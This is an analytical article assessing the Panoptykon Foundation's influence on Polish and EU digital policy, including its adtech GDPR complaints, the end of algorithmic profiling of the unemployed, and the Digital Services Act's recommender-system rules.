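# Panoptykon Foundation: what its campaigns changed in Polish and EU digital policy

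## The foundation and the disagreement over its influence

The Panoptykon Foundation (Fundacja Panoptykon) is a digital rights organisation in Warsaw. It monitors how the Polish state and private companies collect personal data and use algorithms to make decisions about people, and it campaigns for laws that limit both. Since 2009 its work has included police access to phone records, online advertising, the European Union's rules for platforms and artificial intelligence, and the profiling of unemployed people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them or predict something about them. Supporters credit Panoptykon with changing law or official practice in most of these areas. It is hard to establish how much of that credit it deserves, because it rarely campaigned alone and never made the final decisions.

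### People, methods and money

A group of young people set up the foundation in 2009. According to Panoptykon, they refused to treat new technology as a cure-all, at a time when hardly anyone in Polish public debate talked about its risks to privacy. UODO, the Polish data protection authority, adds that they were young lawyers who started out as a watchdog, reading draft laws and objecting to the bad ones. Their first intervention concerned the personal data that Warsaw's public transport system collected from holders of its city card. The foundation's name comes from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a circular prison in which inmates never know whether the guard in the central tower is watching them.

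Much of the work is still reading and arguing. Staff follow bills in Warsaw and Brussels, propose amendments, and file freedom-of-information requests to find out what public bodies do with data. They write for the press and run a podcast. They also use strategic litigation, bringing or supporting court cases to change law or practice beyond the case itself. Ashoka's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* (2015), a profile of Panoptykon's co-founder and president written for an international network of social entrepreneurs, lists 520 information requests, 160 proposed amendments in three years and more than 1,000 media appearances. These figures measure effort and don't show whether ministries accepted the amendments.

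Panoptykon's *Our team* page lists ten people, four of whom work on law and advocacy. Szymielewicz directs strategy and the campaigns on technology companies, Dorota Głowacka handles litigation and platform regulation, Wojciech Klicki covers police and secret services, and Mateusz Wrotny supports legal monitoring. Outside lawyers and researchers help with particular cases.

Panoptykon reported income of PLN 2,446,546 (a little over half a million euros) and spending of PLN 2,272,883 for 2023. Its income was about five times the 2012 figure of PLN 481,771, not adjusted for inflation.

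| Source of income, 2023 | PLN | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civitates (pooled fund of European foundations) | 746,845 | 31% |
| Sigrid Rausing Trust | 438,290 | 18% |
| Active Citizens – National Fund (Norwegian funds) | 277,416 | 11% |
| Open Society Foundations | 264,909 | 11% |
| European AI & Society Fund | 260,661 | 11% |
| Individuals, including tax deductions | 199,786 | 8% |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 82,425 | 3% |
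| Stefan Batory Foundation | 65,000 | 3% |
| Companies | 23,818 | 1% |
| Interest, exchange gains and other | 87,397 | 4% |

Grants made up almost nine-tenths of Panoptykon's budget, and some of the largest were explicitly for policy work. Civitates funds work on platform regulation, and the European AI & Society Fund supports work on AI law. Panoptykon also receives funding from EDRi, the Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, of which it is a member.

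### The case for influence

In its list of achievements, Panoptykon says it exposed a secret draft of an anti-terrorism bill, sound recording on trains and in public offices, and statistics on official access to phone records, which the authorities now publish routinely. It makes the bolder claim that it stopped plans for more cameras in streets and schools, universal wealth audits of individuals, a state data-analysis platform in a form open to abuse, and the profiling of the unemployed. It also says it drove the effort for a law that lets loan applicants learn how their bank profiled them.

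The claims about the foundation's influence are more modest for the EU than for Poland. In Poland, its work is said to have "led to stopping" things. In the EU, it is said to have "inspired" some of the rules on the transparency of platform algorithms and on users' right to contest moderation decisions. "Inspired" is a careful word, but the claim is hard to test because a legislator can take inspiration from many organisations at once.

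Outsiders have made stronger claims. Ashoka credits the foundation with stopping "innumerous" dangerous legislative initiatives, and also lists a first-instance court victory over Meta, a win at the European Court of Human Rights and a successful challenge to behavioural advertising in Belgium. This should not count as independent evidence, because several of the examples and some of the phrasing match Panoptykon's own list almost word for word. Ashoka elected Szymielewicz a fellow in 2015 because it considered her the first person in Poland to stand up for citizens' rights specifically against surveillance. It was judging a new idea and a promising method, before most of the outcomes now in dispute.

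The most recent recognition came from the data protection authority, UODO. Its *Awards for data protection activities presented* (2025) names both Panoptykon and Szymielewicz as winners of the Michał Serzycki Award, alongside the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the children's rights campaigner Konrad Ciesiołkiewicz. UODO cited long service in protecting privacy, raising public awareness of surveillance, and building a strong independent organisation. The award honours educational and informational work, so it is good evidence of Panoptykon's standing but weak evidence that any particular law would have turned out differently without it.

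The prize was not a reward for praising the authority, which Szymielewicz called deeply politicised, under-resourced and ineffective in European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*, which dates from before the 2023 parliamentary election. By 2025 the authority had a different president. The same fund describes Szymielewicz as one of the driving forces behind joint civil society work on enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms. As a funder of Panoptykon, it has an interest in thinking well of the foundation. Sigrid Rausing Trust, another large donor, describes the foundation's work in *Panoptykon Foundation* but credits it with no specific result.

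Szymielewicz has also advised the government. Ashoka lists consulting roles at the Ministry of Administration and Digitalisation from 2011 to 2016 and at the Ministry of Digitalisation in 2024–2025. In the earlier period she sat on a consulting body that helped to design new laws. These roles can be read as access, since officials wanted the expertise and a campaigner who advises them can change a draft before outsiders see it, or as closeness to the people a watchdog is supposed to watch. The accounts give some support to the second reading, because the Ministry of Administration and Digitalisation granted Panoptykon PLN 41,428 in 2013 and PLN 85,970 in 2014, the latter about a tenth of the foundation's income that year. The money paid for educational materials, including a card game about data.

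In an ordinary consultation on a bill to keep minors away from harmful online content, the Polish government listed Panoptykon among the bodies that had commented, alongside telecoms chambers, the American Chamber of Commerce and the conservative legal institute Ordo Iuris. The listing shows only that the foundation sent in comments.

### The case for doubt

No named critic has fully argued that Panoptykon's influence is overrated. The doubt is an inference from the record, based first on the fact that the foundation cannot repeal a regulation, vote on a directive or order a company to do anything. Courts, governments and parliaments did those things, often after pressure from several organisations. Panoptykon concedes part of this in its own list, which describes persuading the Ombudsman, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, to join the campaign against profiling the unemployed. The Ombudsman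 can challenge laws before the Constitutional Tribunal, which rules on whether statutes and regulations comply with the constitution.

Panoptykon deserves credit for an institution's action only where someone can show that the institution acted because of Panoptykon and would not have done so anyway. Where that can be shown, it would be odd to deny Panoptykon credit because the institution held the legal powers, since advocacy consists of getting institutions to use those powers.

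Many of the listed successes are projects that did not go ahead. Governments also abandon projects for lack of money or because a minister leaves, so campaigners may overestimate their own influence. Other wins are procedural. Publishing how often the police consult phone records helps journalists and researchers but does not restrict police access to the records. Court victories may not be final, because first-instance judgments can be appealed.

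### The complaints against Google and IAB Europe

Panoptykon's most open critics have come from the advertising industry, and the dispute began over real-time bidding, which auctions advertising space when someone opens a web page. Software sends a "bid request" describing the visitor to tens or hundreds of companies, which then bid to show an advertisement. The two main systems are Google's Authorized Buyers and OpenRTB, a technical standard from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), whose European association is IAB Europe.

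On 28 January 2019, Panoptykon filed complaints about both systems with the Polish authority under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation (Panoptykon, 2019). It alleged that companies sent out far more data than they needed to place an advertisement and lost control of it afterwards, and that users could neither see nor correct the data. In its view, these faults came from the system's design. Its boldest claim was that Google and IAB Europe were "controllers", the GDPR's term for those who decide why and how personal data is processed, because they set the rules for everyone else.

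In *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening*, Szymielewicz (2019) cited an IAB content category for incest and abuse support, and Google categories such as eating disorders and left-wing politics. From May to December 2018, Panoptykon had also asked data brokers and other firms for the profiles they held on individuals. Most refused, saying they could not identify the person asking.

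IAB Europe (2019) responded the same day, saying that the complaints had the wrong target and demonstrated no breach. It compared them to blaming road builders for drivers who speed, arguing that the possibility of misusing a standard does not prove that anyone has misused it. Google's spokeswoman told The Irish Times (*Online ad industry rejects complaints of targeting users*) that company policy barred advertisers from targeting people by health, race or sexual orientation. That may well be true, but the complaints were about who receives the data during the auction, regardless of which advertisement wins.

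Savare and Kapur, writing for the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *The Parties Are Different, but the Song Remains the Same*, objected that the complaint recycled arguments already before the Irish and British regulators and would improperly stretch the legal definition of a controller. They were right about the recycling, as Panoptykon had itself acknowledged. Its complaint built on those that Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale had made in September 2018. It added a Polish complainant and the Polish investigation.

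Szymielewicz replied to the road-builder argument that IAB's specification encouraged companies to share user data. It "strongly recommended" including user identifiers and warned that a request without certain data would lose much of its value. The response to the claim that the categories describe web pages and not people was that a library may label a shelf "substance abuse" but may not put that label on a person who walks up to it.

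The dispute intensified in February, when the complainants submitted further documents. EDRi's *Google and IAB knowingly enabling intrusive profiling* presented these as proof that IAB had known all along that its system was incompatible with the GDPR. McCarthy's (2019) *IAB denies any GDPR wrongdoing as complaints are filed with regulators* reported that IAB called the allegations "false and intentionally damaging". EDRi was hardly neutral, as Szymielewicz was its vice-president at the time.

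The decision on the IAB complaint fell to the Belgian authority rather than the Polish one. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European seat takes the lead, and UODO's *RODO a systemy kodowania danych o zgodach użytkowników* places IAB Europe's seat in Belgium. It is unclear what became of the Polish complaint against Google. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Google's ad exchange in May 2019, but AdExchanger's *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* (2019) traced it to Ryan's complaint of the previous September.

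The Belgian DPA announced in *IAB Europe held responsible for a mechanism that infringes the GDPR* (2022) that it had found a series of breaches, and in January 2023 it approved IAB Europe's plan to correct them. Belgian DPA (2022) lists the complainants as Ryan, two other individuals, Szymielewicz (with Panoptykon acting for her) and two further organisations.

The case had also changed subject, because the decision dealt with IAB Europe's consent framework, the system behind many cookie pop-ups, which stores each user's choices in a short code. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that the code was not personal data and that it was not the controller. In September 2022 the Belgian court sent the main questions to the EU's Court of Justice, at the request of Panoptykon and the other complainants, according to Panoptykon (2022). The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the code is personal data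 when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that IAB Europe is jointly responsible for it, though not automatically for what other companies do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the breaches in the consent framework. It declined to hold IAB Europe responsible for processing under OpenRTB.

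Panoptykon and its allies won on the consent pop-ups, but IAB Europe's road-builder defence survived on the bidding standard, the original target of the Polish complaint. "Successfully challenging" the behavioural advertising system, as Ashoka puts it, is a generous description of this result.

Prominent critics of Panoptykon inside Poland, whether ministers, companies or commentators, are hard to find. This is weak evidence of approval, since people who disagree with a ten-person foundation can ignore it. The most obvious thing a critic could question is its funding. Besides the ministry grants, Google paid for several projects between 2013 and 2019, mostly training for journalists. Panoptykon states in *Before you donate* that it takes no funds that could limit its independence and may return a donation it suspects is an attempt at influence. The 2019 accounts are better evidence of independence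 than this policy, since they record PLN 36,263 from Google Poland in the year that Panoptykon filed its complaint against Google.

### Three tests

Arguments about Panoptykon's influence often conflate three questions that can have different answers. One is causation, or whether the outcome would have come without the foundation, perhaps later or in a weaker form. This raises the problem of attribution, because others also pushed for the same results. Timing and citations of Panoptykon's material by a court or ministry provide a little evidence, but a campaign that came before a decision did not necessarily produce it.

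To assess substance, one compares what Panoptykon asked for in its complaints and proposed amendments with what the judgment or law provides.

Practice is what officials, companies and police do afterwards, and it needs its own test because a formal win can leave it unchanged. Panoptykon complained that the Polish news site Interia.pl would not show readers the advertising profiles it held on them. In January 2022, Panoptykon reported that the data protection authority agreed people should have access to such profiles, but that they still had no way to get it.

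## The end of unemployed profiling in Poland

From May 2014 until 2019, Polish labour offices used a computer program to sort every registered unemployed person into one of three groups. A person's group determined what help the office could offer. Parliament abolished the system after a court case that partly vindicated Panoptykon. But the court rejected one of the foundation's main demands and left the government free to keep profiling under a better-written law.

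### How the scoring worked

A coalition of Civic Platform and the Polish People's Party introduced profiling. When the labour ministry began work on it in 2012, more than two million people were out of work and there was little money to help them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people got a place on an active programme, such as training or subsidised work. About 90 per cent of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority for these places, so the priority rules did little to narrow the choice and local offices largely decided whom to help.

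The new procedure began with a questionnaire of 24 questions. Software filled in eight answers from the unemployment register, including age, sex, education and degree of disability. An official got the other sixteen by interviewing the person and had to match each reply to a fixed list of options. Most questions allowed only one answer, so if someone had registered both to find work and to get health insurance, the official decided which to record as the "main reason" for registering.

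Each answer, or combination of answers, scored between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. According to the Constitutional Tribunal's full judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the highest-scoring answers included a low level of education, long-term unemployment and not looking for work independently. The first twelve questions measured "distance from the labour market" and the last eleven measured "readiness to enter or return to" it. Question thirteen, on obstacles to finding work, counted towards both. The program added up the points for each measure, applied coefficients, compared the results with fixed cut-offs and then recommended a profile.

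| Profile | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work largely by themselves | Job placement; in justified cases also counselling, training, vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who needed more support | Almost everything the office offered, including training and subsidised work |
| III | People furthest from work, or whom officials thought uninterested in it | The Activation and Integration Programme, special programmes, supported employment and social cooperatives; counselling in justified cases |

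Panoptykon collected data from 104 randomly chosen labour offices and found that 40 of them ran neither the Activation and Integration Programme nor any special programme. People in profile III at those offices could end up with no help at all, even though the ministry described that profile as the most intensive support. People who refused to be profiled lost their unemployed status and the health insurance that came with it.

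Officials made the final decision and could choose a different profile if they justified it in writing. They did so in under 4 per cent of cases, although among the 35 offices in Panoptykon's figures, some changed profiles fairly often and others almost never.

The ministry had calibrated the formula's cut-offs to put 20% of unemployed people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, whatever their individual needs. Neither parliament nor the public knew about this target. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed it to 15–70–15, which it expected to affect "hundreds of thousands of people" across the country.

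According to ministry figures for the first two years, cited by the Tribunal, about 70 per cent of people were in profile II, about 30 per cent in profile III and only a handful in profile I. The ministry had planned for 20 per cent, and later 15 per cent, to be in profile III, the group with the least dependable help.

### Getting the formula out of the ministry

Before the system started, Panoptykon sent the ministry comments on the draft regulation in *Stanowisko Fundacji Panoptykon dotyczące projektu rozporządzenia o profilowaniu pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (15 January 2014). In June 2014 it asked for the questionnaire. The ministry sent the questions and asked the foundation not to circulate them, but Panoptykon put them on its website.

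The questions were of limited use without the scoring, so on 20 July 2015 Panoptykon requested the score for each answer and the cut-offs between profiles. The ministry replied that this was not public information, and in September the foundation took the ministry to court.

In October 2015, while the case was pending, Panoptykon published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report that Jędrzej Niklas and Katarzyna Szymielewicz wrote with the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska. It used statistics from about 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. In its summary, Panoptykon (2016) argued that the system was opaque and discriminatory. It proposed amending profiling rather than abolishing it. It wanted transparent criteria, rules set out in generally applicable law instead of internal documents, the removal of terms based on stereotypes, and a way for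 people to appeal against their profile.

The ministry's case for secrecy had some merit. It argued that people who knew how their answers were scored could rehearse them, and would then receive help that didn't suit their actual needs. It also compared the scoring to a blank exam paper, which Polish courts had sometimes treated as outside the freedom-of-information law.

The Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw rejected the ministry's argument on 5 April 2016 (*II SAB/Wa 1012/15*). It held that the scores were public information because they were fixed in advance and involved no judgement by an individual official. It also noted that the ministry had undermined its own position by arguing, in the alternative, that they were public information requiring a special justification. The court ordered the minister only to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment,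 which left open a formal refusal on other grounds, but the documents still became public.

This is Panoptykon's clearest success in the affair. Acting alone, the foundation requested specific material from the ministry, which refused, then released it after a court ruled in the foundation's favour.

Researchers continued to use the disclosed material long afterwards. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur used the scored questionnaire and the ministry's handbook for officials to check each item against the statute and the regulation. One question asked what a person would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included taking a job without a contract. The handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude, so the state gave people credit for being willing to accept work that violated the Labour Code.

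Panoptykon's lawsuit made it possible to study the formula, but the most damaging discovery about it, the hidden 20–60–20 target, came from internal presentations and statistical reports. The ministry gave these to the researchers voluntarily after it later changed its position. The documents also showed that a team of officials had settled the initial scores in discussion, without statistical analysis. A first version of the algorithm existed in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law that it supposedly carried out. Sztandar-Sztanderska had co-written the foundation's report, so her later work is not an independent assessment of the campaign, although the ministry's documents support its main findings.

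### The Ombudsman's case

Panoptykon may have persuaded the Ombudsman to act. The surviving letters make this plausible but do not prove it. On 31 May 2016, the Ombudsman wrote to the labour minister that Panoptykon and the data protection inspector, UODO's predecessor, had raised doubts about profiling. But the Ombudsman's office had first written to the ministry on 19 December 2014, ten months before Panoptykon's report appeared, so the report cannot have started the office's interest, though an earlier approach from the foundation might have. The inspector had objected in April 2014 that people should be able to learn about profiling from a statute, not from a regulation or a handbook, which is close to the argument that eventually won.

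The Ombudsman was also a less hostile critic than Panoptykon. In an earlier letter, *Do MPiPS ws. ochrony danych osobowych podczas profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, the office praised the aims of the reform but complained that data protection rules were arriving late. The ministry quoted the praise against Panoptykon in the disclosure case. Adam Bodnar, Ombudsman from September 2015, finally went to the Tribunal in December 2016. In his application, *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), he too approved of the idea of dividing the unemployed into profiles, but objected to its legal form.

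Bodnar's two main complaints were that the statute gave people no adequate way to appeal against their profile, and that it let the minister decide by regulation which personal data went into profiling. Under the constitution, only a statute can set rules on what information people must disclose and how the state collects it.

The Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. The operative part, published in English as *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018), contains two findings:

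- The statute was constitutional even though it provided no separate appeal against a profile.
- The provision that let the minister determine how profiling worked was unconstitutional, and would lose force twelve months after publication of the judgment.

The Tribunal discontinued the rest of the case, including the direct challenge to the regulation.

The Tribunal reasoned that people did not need a right to appeal their profile because it did not finally decide their rights. A profile ruled out some kinds of help, but a person could contest a later decision to refuse a particular benefit or remove their unemployed status. The judges cited a case in which an office had refused a woman a study grant because she was in profile III. A court in Poznań overturned the refusal in 2016 and told the officials to assess her situation properly instead of relying on a standard questionnaire. The Tribunal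 considered such delayed review good enough, and accepted that parliament could put efficiency ahead of a right to challenge every preliminary step.

Going to court is a weak remedy for most people in her position. She could challenge a specific refusal, but someone in profile III whose office never offered anything had no such decision to contest, and few unemployed people are likely to sue over a training course.

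On the legal form of the rules, the Sejm (the lower house of parliament), the Prosecutor General and the data protection inspector all agreed with the Ombudsman that the statute was defective. Only the labour minister defended it. One could see the defect by reading the statute, without knowing how many points an unemployed person got for being over 50.

The judges still used Panoptykon's material. They noted that Panoptykon had published the questionnaire and the handbook, which the administration had not put on its official websites, and they cited the foundation's statistics and the Warsaw disclosure case. In their reasoning, they also objected that the questionnaire modified the criteria in the regulation although it was not a source of law. This is better evidence of influence than a mention in a list of consulted organisations, but it doesn't show that the Tribunal would have ruled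 differently without the foundation, because many participants had already conceded the point.

The judgment only partly met the 2015 demands. The Tribunal ruled, as Panoptykon had wanted, that the rules belonged in a statute. But Panoptykon did not get the right of appeal, and the Tribunal did not decide whether the scoring discriminated against anyone.

### Why parliament dropped profiling

Parliament repealed the profiling rules by the Act of 26 April 2019, less than eleven months after the judgment. It could instead have kept profiling by writing the list of data into the statute. In 2017 the Sejm had told the Tribunal that it considered profiling necessary and saw a need only for more detailed rules. The judgment made some change necessary by the summer of 2019, but it does not explain why the government chose to abolish profiling rather than amend the rules.

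Profiling probably ended in large part because of dissatisfaction inside the labour offices. In a ministry survey of every office, almost 45 per cent of respondents said that profiling did not help to direct assistance better, while almost 35 per cent found it useful. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had also criticised the system.

The change of government in November 2015 may have made repeal easier, but the new government did not act quickly. Law and Justice had not introduced profiling and had no reason to be attached to it, and by May 2016 the press was reporting that the ministry was considering changes. Yet the ministry defended the system in full before the Tribunal in February 2017, and it had published no draft amendment by the time of the judgment.

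Registered unemployment had also fallen, from 13.4 per cent when work on profiling began to 6.5 per cent in November 2017, when about 1.07 million people were on the register. The ministry had wanted a way to ration scarce places among more than two million people. The timing suggests that this need had shrunk, but the figures do not show what ministers were thinking.

Profiling most likely ended because the judgment set a deadline and, by then, too few people in government wanted profiling enough to save it. Panoptykon contributed to the judgment and to the system's bad reputation. Without the foundation, the inspector would still have objected, the labour offices would still have complained, and the Ombudsman might still have sued, perhaps later. It is therefore fair to say that Panoptykon helped to end profiling, but too strong to say that the foundation stopped it.

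In a 2019 article published by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, Niklas credited Panoptykon with starting the debate about the system. Niklas also co-wrote Panoptykon's own report, so the credit is not independent. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch remarked that the case had drawn little public attention. That is compatible with the earlier credit, because the campaign relied on information requests, court papers and letters between officials, and did not need a large audience. But the lack of attention does count against any suggestion that public pressure forced the government to retreat.

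### Whether profiling came back

Kuba and Staszewska (2022) warned in *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* that because the court had struck down the rules on formal grounds, parliament might one day return to profiling, possibly with the more advanced statistical or AI tools that other countries were trying. The ruling would not prevent this if a statute listed the data properly. The EU's data protection regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Polish system always left the final choice to an official, at least on paper.

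After the repeal, offices went back to using individual action plans, which take account of a person's education, experience and ability to take up work. Six years later, the Act of 20 March 2025 on the labour market and employment services replaced the older statute that June. It kept the action plans and did not restore the three profiles, and no comparable national scoring tool is publicly known. Judged by its effect on practice, this is one of Panoptykon's better results, because officials stopped using the profiling program and it has not returned so far. However, abolishing the formula did not in itself create more places on training courses, so unemployed people may not be getting more help.

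### The right to an explanation from a bank

In the same spring that it repealed profiling, parliament gave private loan applicants the right to know what a bank's assessment of their creditworthiness was based on, whether or not a computer had made the decision. Panoptykon had campaigned for this right, which the unemployed had never had. Businesses already had a right to an explanation.

An Act of 21 February 2019, which adapted Polish law to the EU's data protection rules, extended that right to individuals. Under article 70a of the Banking Law, a bank must give any applicant who asks, whether or not it refused them, a written explanation of its assessment, including the factors and personal data that affected it. The right also covers assessments in which a person took part, so applicants avoid the usual argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. The AI Act created a right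 to explanation at EU level five years later.

This provision is closer to what Panoptykon wanted than anything in the Tribunal's judgment. Unemployed people in profile III had no right to learn how their answers had produced the result, whereas a loan applicant can at least ask. A bank has to name the factors that mattered, but the provision does not require it to disclose its scoring formula or the exact weight of each factor, which Panoptykon had got the labour ministry to release.

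Its effect on practice is much harder to judge, because article 70a doesn't require banks to report how many requests they receive or how they answer them, and there is no public count of borrowers who had used the right by 2026. A letter that lists "income" and "credit history" might satisfy a bank's lawyers but give the applicant almost no information. A useful explanation would let the applicant correct a wrong entry or understand what to change before applying again.

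## Influence on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Panoptykon says it "inspired" parts of the Digital Services Act. One way to test this is to compare the European Commission's December 2020 draft with the foundation's demands during the negotiations and the final 2022 regulation. Campaigning in 2021 cannot have created a rule that was already in the draft, but it may have helped keep it there.

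### The two rules on feeds

Two articles of the DSA deal directly with recommender systems, the algorithms platforms use to select and order what each user sees. Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their ranking, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 covers only very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed.

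Article 38 of the Digital Services Act is weak evidence of Panoptykon's influence, because the Commission's draft already let users opt out of profiling. The foundation acknowledged this in *Can the EU Digital Services Act contest the power of Big Tech's algorithms?* (2021), but objected that platforms could still use "dark patterns" (interfaces designed to manipulate a choice) to steer people away from the opt-out. It wanted profiling to be off by default.

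Christel Schaldemose, the MEP leading the European Parliament's work on the law, also wanted personalised recommendations off by default. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), quoting the news site Euractiv, reports that this idea failed and the Parliament settled for the option without profiling.

Panoptykon has a somewhat better claim to have influenced Article 27. The draft required only very large platforms to disclose their main parameters. By July 2021, with Panoptykon's support, MEPs had tabled amendments requiring platforms to disclose what their algorithms optimise for, which criteria they use and how much each one matters. The final text covers the criteria and their relative importance, but does not explicitly require disclosure of the optimisation goal. It also extends the duty to smaller platforms, as the free-expression organisation ARTICLE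 19 had asked in its *Digital Services Act* (2021).

The rule is vague about how much a platform has to reveal. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) warned of "transparency theater", since a platform could tell users they are seeing a post because they liked similar ones, which explains almost nothing.

### What happened to the other demands

| Subject | Commission's draft | Panoptykon's demand | Final DSA |
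|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' recommender systems | No duty to allow them | Very large platforms must let users choose them | No duty to allow them |
| Manipulative design | No specific ban | A ban | A ban with exceptions (Article 25) |
| Advertising | Mainly disclosure | No targeting based on inferences about users | No profiling-based ads that use sensitive data or target minors (Articles 26 and 28) |
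| Risks from algorithms | Self-assessment, audits, and data access for vetted academic researchers | Audits, approval by the regulator, and data access for researchers, NGOs and journalists | Self-assessment, audits, and data access for vetted researchers, including some outside universities (Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40) |
| Removal of content | Reasons and routes of appeal | Specific reasons, proportionate sanctions and effective appeals | Reasons and routes of appeal (Articles 17, 20 and 21) |

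The most ambitious of these demands was that platforms be required to allow third-party recommender systems. A person could keep their Facebook account and contacts but let another company or a non-profit rank the posts. Panoptykon hoped this would create a market for algorithms that did not depend on holding people's attention. ARTICLE 19 also proposed this obligation in May 2021, but it did not become law.

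In August 2021, Panoptykon described its advocacy as "largely successful". By then it had helped persuade MEPs to table some of the more than 2,200 amendments that members of the lead committee had submitted. Getting amendments tabled is an achievement for a small organisation, but a much smaller one than changing the law.

The ban on manipulative design fits Panoptykon's demands better, because it was added after the draft. Consumer groups had also pushed for a ban. The ban, in Article 25, does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer law or the GDPR, so it excludes many cookie pop-ups.

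Panoptykon argued that banning the use of sensitive data in advertising would achieve little because algorithms find substitutes for it. The hours someone spends online may indicate whether they have a job, and the pages they like may indicate their sexual orientation. The foundation therefore wanted platforms to personalise advertising and feeds only with information that users had deliberately provided. It also supported a complete ban on behavioural advertising, although it doubted that a majority would vote for one. The final Digital Services Act instead restricts the use of sensitive data and protects minors, but otherwise allows platforms to profile adults for advertising.

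Panoptykon's contribution is harder to identify where it worked with other organisations. Penfrat (2021), in EDRi's policy paper on the DSA, acknowledged substantive written input from Panoptykon, Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and IT-Pol Denmark, but did not attribute particular recommendations to any of them. Access Now (2021) also published its own amendments. For most of the DSA, the evidence shows only that Panoptykon was part of a coalition that won some improvements.

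### SIN against Facebook

Panoptykon's role is much clearer in the court case it organised over content removal. The Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) is a Polish organisation that educates people about drugs and tries to reduce the harm to those who take them. In 2018, Facebook removed SIN's groups and its page, which had 16,000 followers, for violating "Community Standards". In January 2019, Instagram removed one of SIN's accounts. According to Panoptykon's *SIN vs Facebook case*, SIN never learned which posts had broken the rules.

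SIN sued Facebook on 7 May 2019, with legal support from Panoptykon. Wardyński & Partners' *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* confirms that the law firm represented SIN without charge at Panoptykon's request. Digital Freedom Fund's *Facebook's private censorship* records a grant of €65,650 to Panoptykon for the litigation. Without the foundation, SIN might not have been able to bring such a long case against so large a company.

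Much of the early dispute was about language. Facebook refused to accept the court papers because nobody on its Irish litigation team spoke Polish, although it served millions of people in Polish. The court made SIN pay PLN 8,841.56 for a translation, and supporters raised the money in less than five days. In 2019, the court issued an interim order that barred Facebook from removing SIN's remaining pages and required it to preserve the deleted ones. A higher panel upheld the order in May 2021. Panoptykon Foundation's *Who will not be blocked by Facebook?* (2021) explained that SIN could now continue its work on the platform without fear of suddenly losing its audience.

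On 13 March 2024, the Warsaw court ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had infringed SIN's personal rights by removing its content without a proper explanation or a real chance to appeal. It ordered Meta to restore the pages and apologise publicly. It also held that Polish courts could hear the case even though Meta's terms required disputes to be heard in Ireland. Meta appealed. Panoptykon Foundation's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025) reported that the deleted content was still offline more than a year after the judgment.

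The case gave SIN practical protection for the pages it still had, but the ruling on the removed pages was not final and had not restored them. It is also hard to attribute the DSA's rules on content removal to the case. SIN filed the lawsuit before the Commission published its draft, so the case may have been a useful example in Brussels. But the draft already covered reasons for removal, internal complaints and outside dispute settlement, and campaigners and politicians across Europe were then making similar criticisms of platforms.

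Panoptykon also says the judgment "spurred" the Polish government to propose a quick procedure for restoring wrongly removed content. This is plausible, though in January 2021, under a different government, the justice ministry had already proposed a Free Speech Council with the power to order platforms to restore lawful posts.

### The alternative feeds in practice

Very large platforms had to submit their first assessments of "systemic risks", such as risks to elections or mental health, in August 2023. Szymielewicz and Głowacka drafted *Fixing Recommender Systems*, People vs Big Tech's guide to what the Commission should look for. It described six ways recommender systems might cause harm, including promoting posts that almost break a platform's rules, rewarding people who provoke the strongest reactions, and building in addictive features. It also listed technical details platforms should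 disclose, such as the data they feed into an algorithm and the measure they train it to optimise.

According to the briefing, researchers could not reliably separate the effects of an algorithm from ordinary human behaviour because platforms controlled the necessary data. Szymielewicz appeared in the briefing as an adviser to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, not as Panoptykon's president, and 18 other people contributed.

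The platforms seem to have taken little notice. Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, published in February 2026, cites a joint civil society review which found that the first assessments reused old material and concentrated on content moderation instead of design. It also describes the proposals for safer platforms that Panoptykon and its allies developed in 2024. The foundation now advocates safer default settings combined with personalisation that users start and control. Szymielewicz discusses options including "bridging-based ranking", which rewards posts that people with opposing political views engage with constructively. Another option is to rank reliable news higher, though she concedes that this would require agreement on what counts as reliable.

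Szymielewicz said that very large platforms had all built the alternative feeds required by Article 38, but that these were "poor" in usability and value. Most showed posts in date order or followed popular topics, so people got irrelevant or low-quality material. Few people chose them, and many who did soon switched back. Szymielewicz campaigns for third-party feeds, so she has a reason to find the platforms' own alternatives inadequate, but she also cited the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, which found that most of them were hard to reach and poorly understood.

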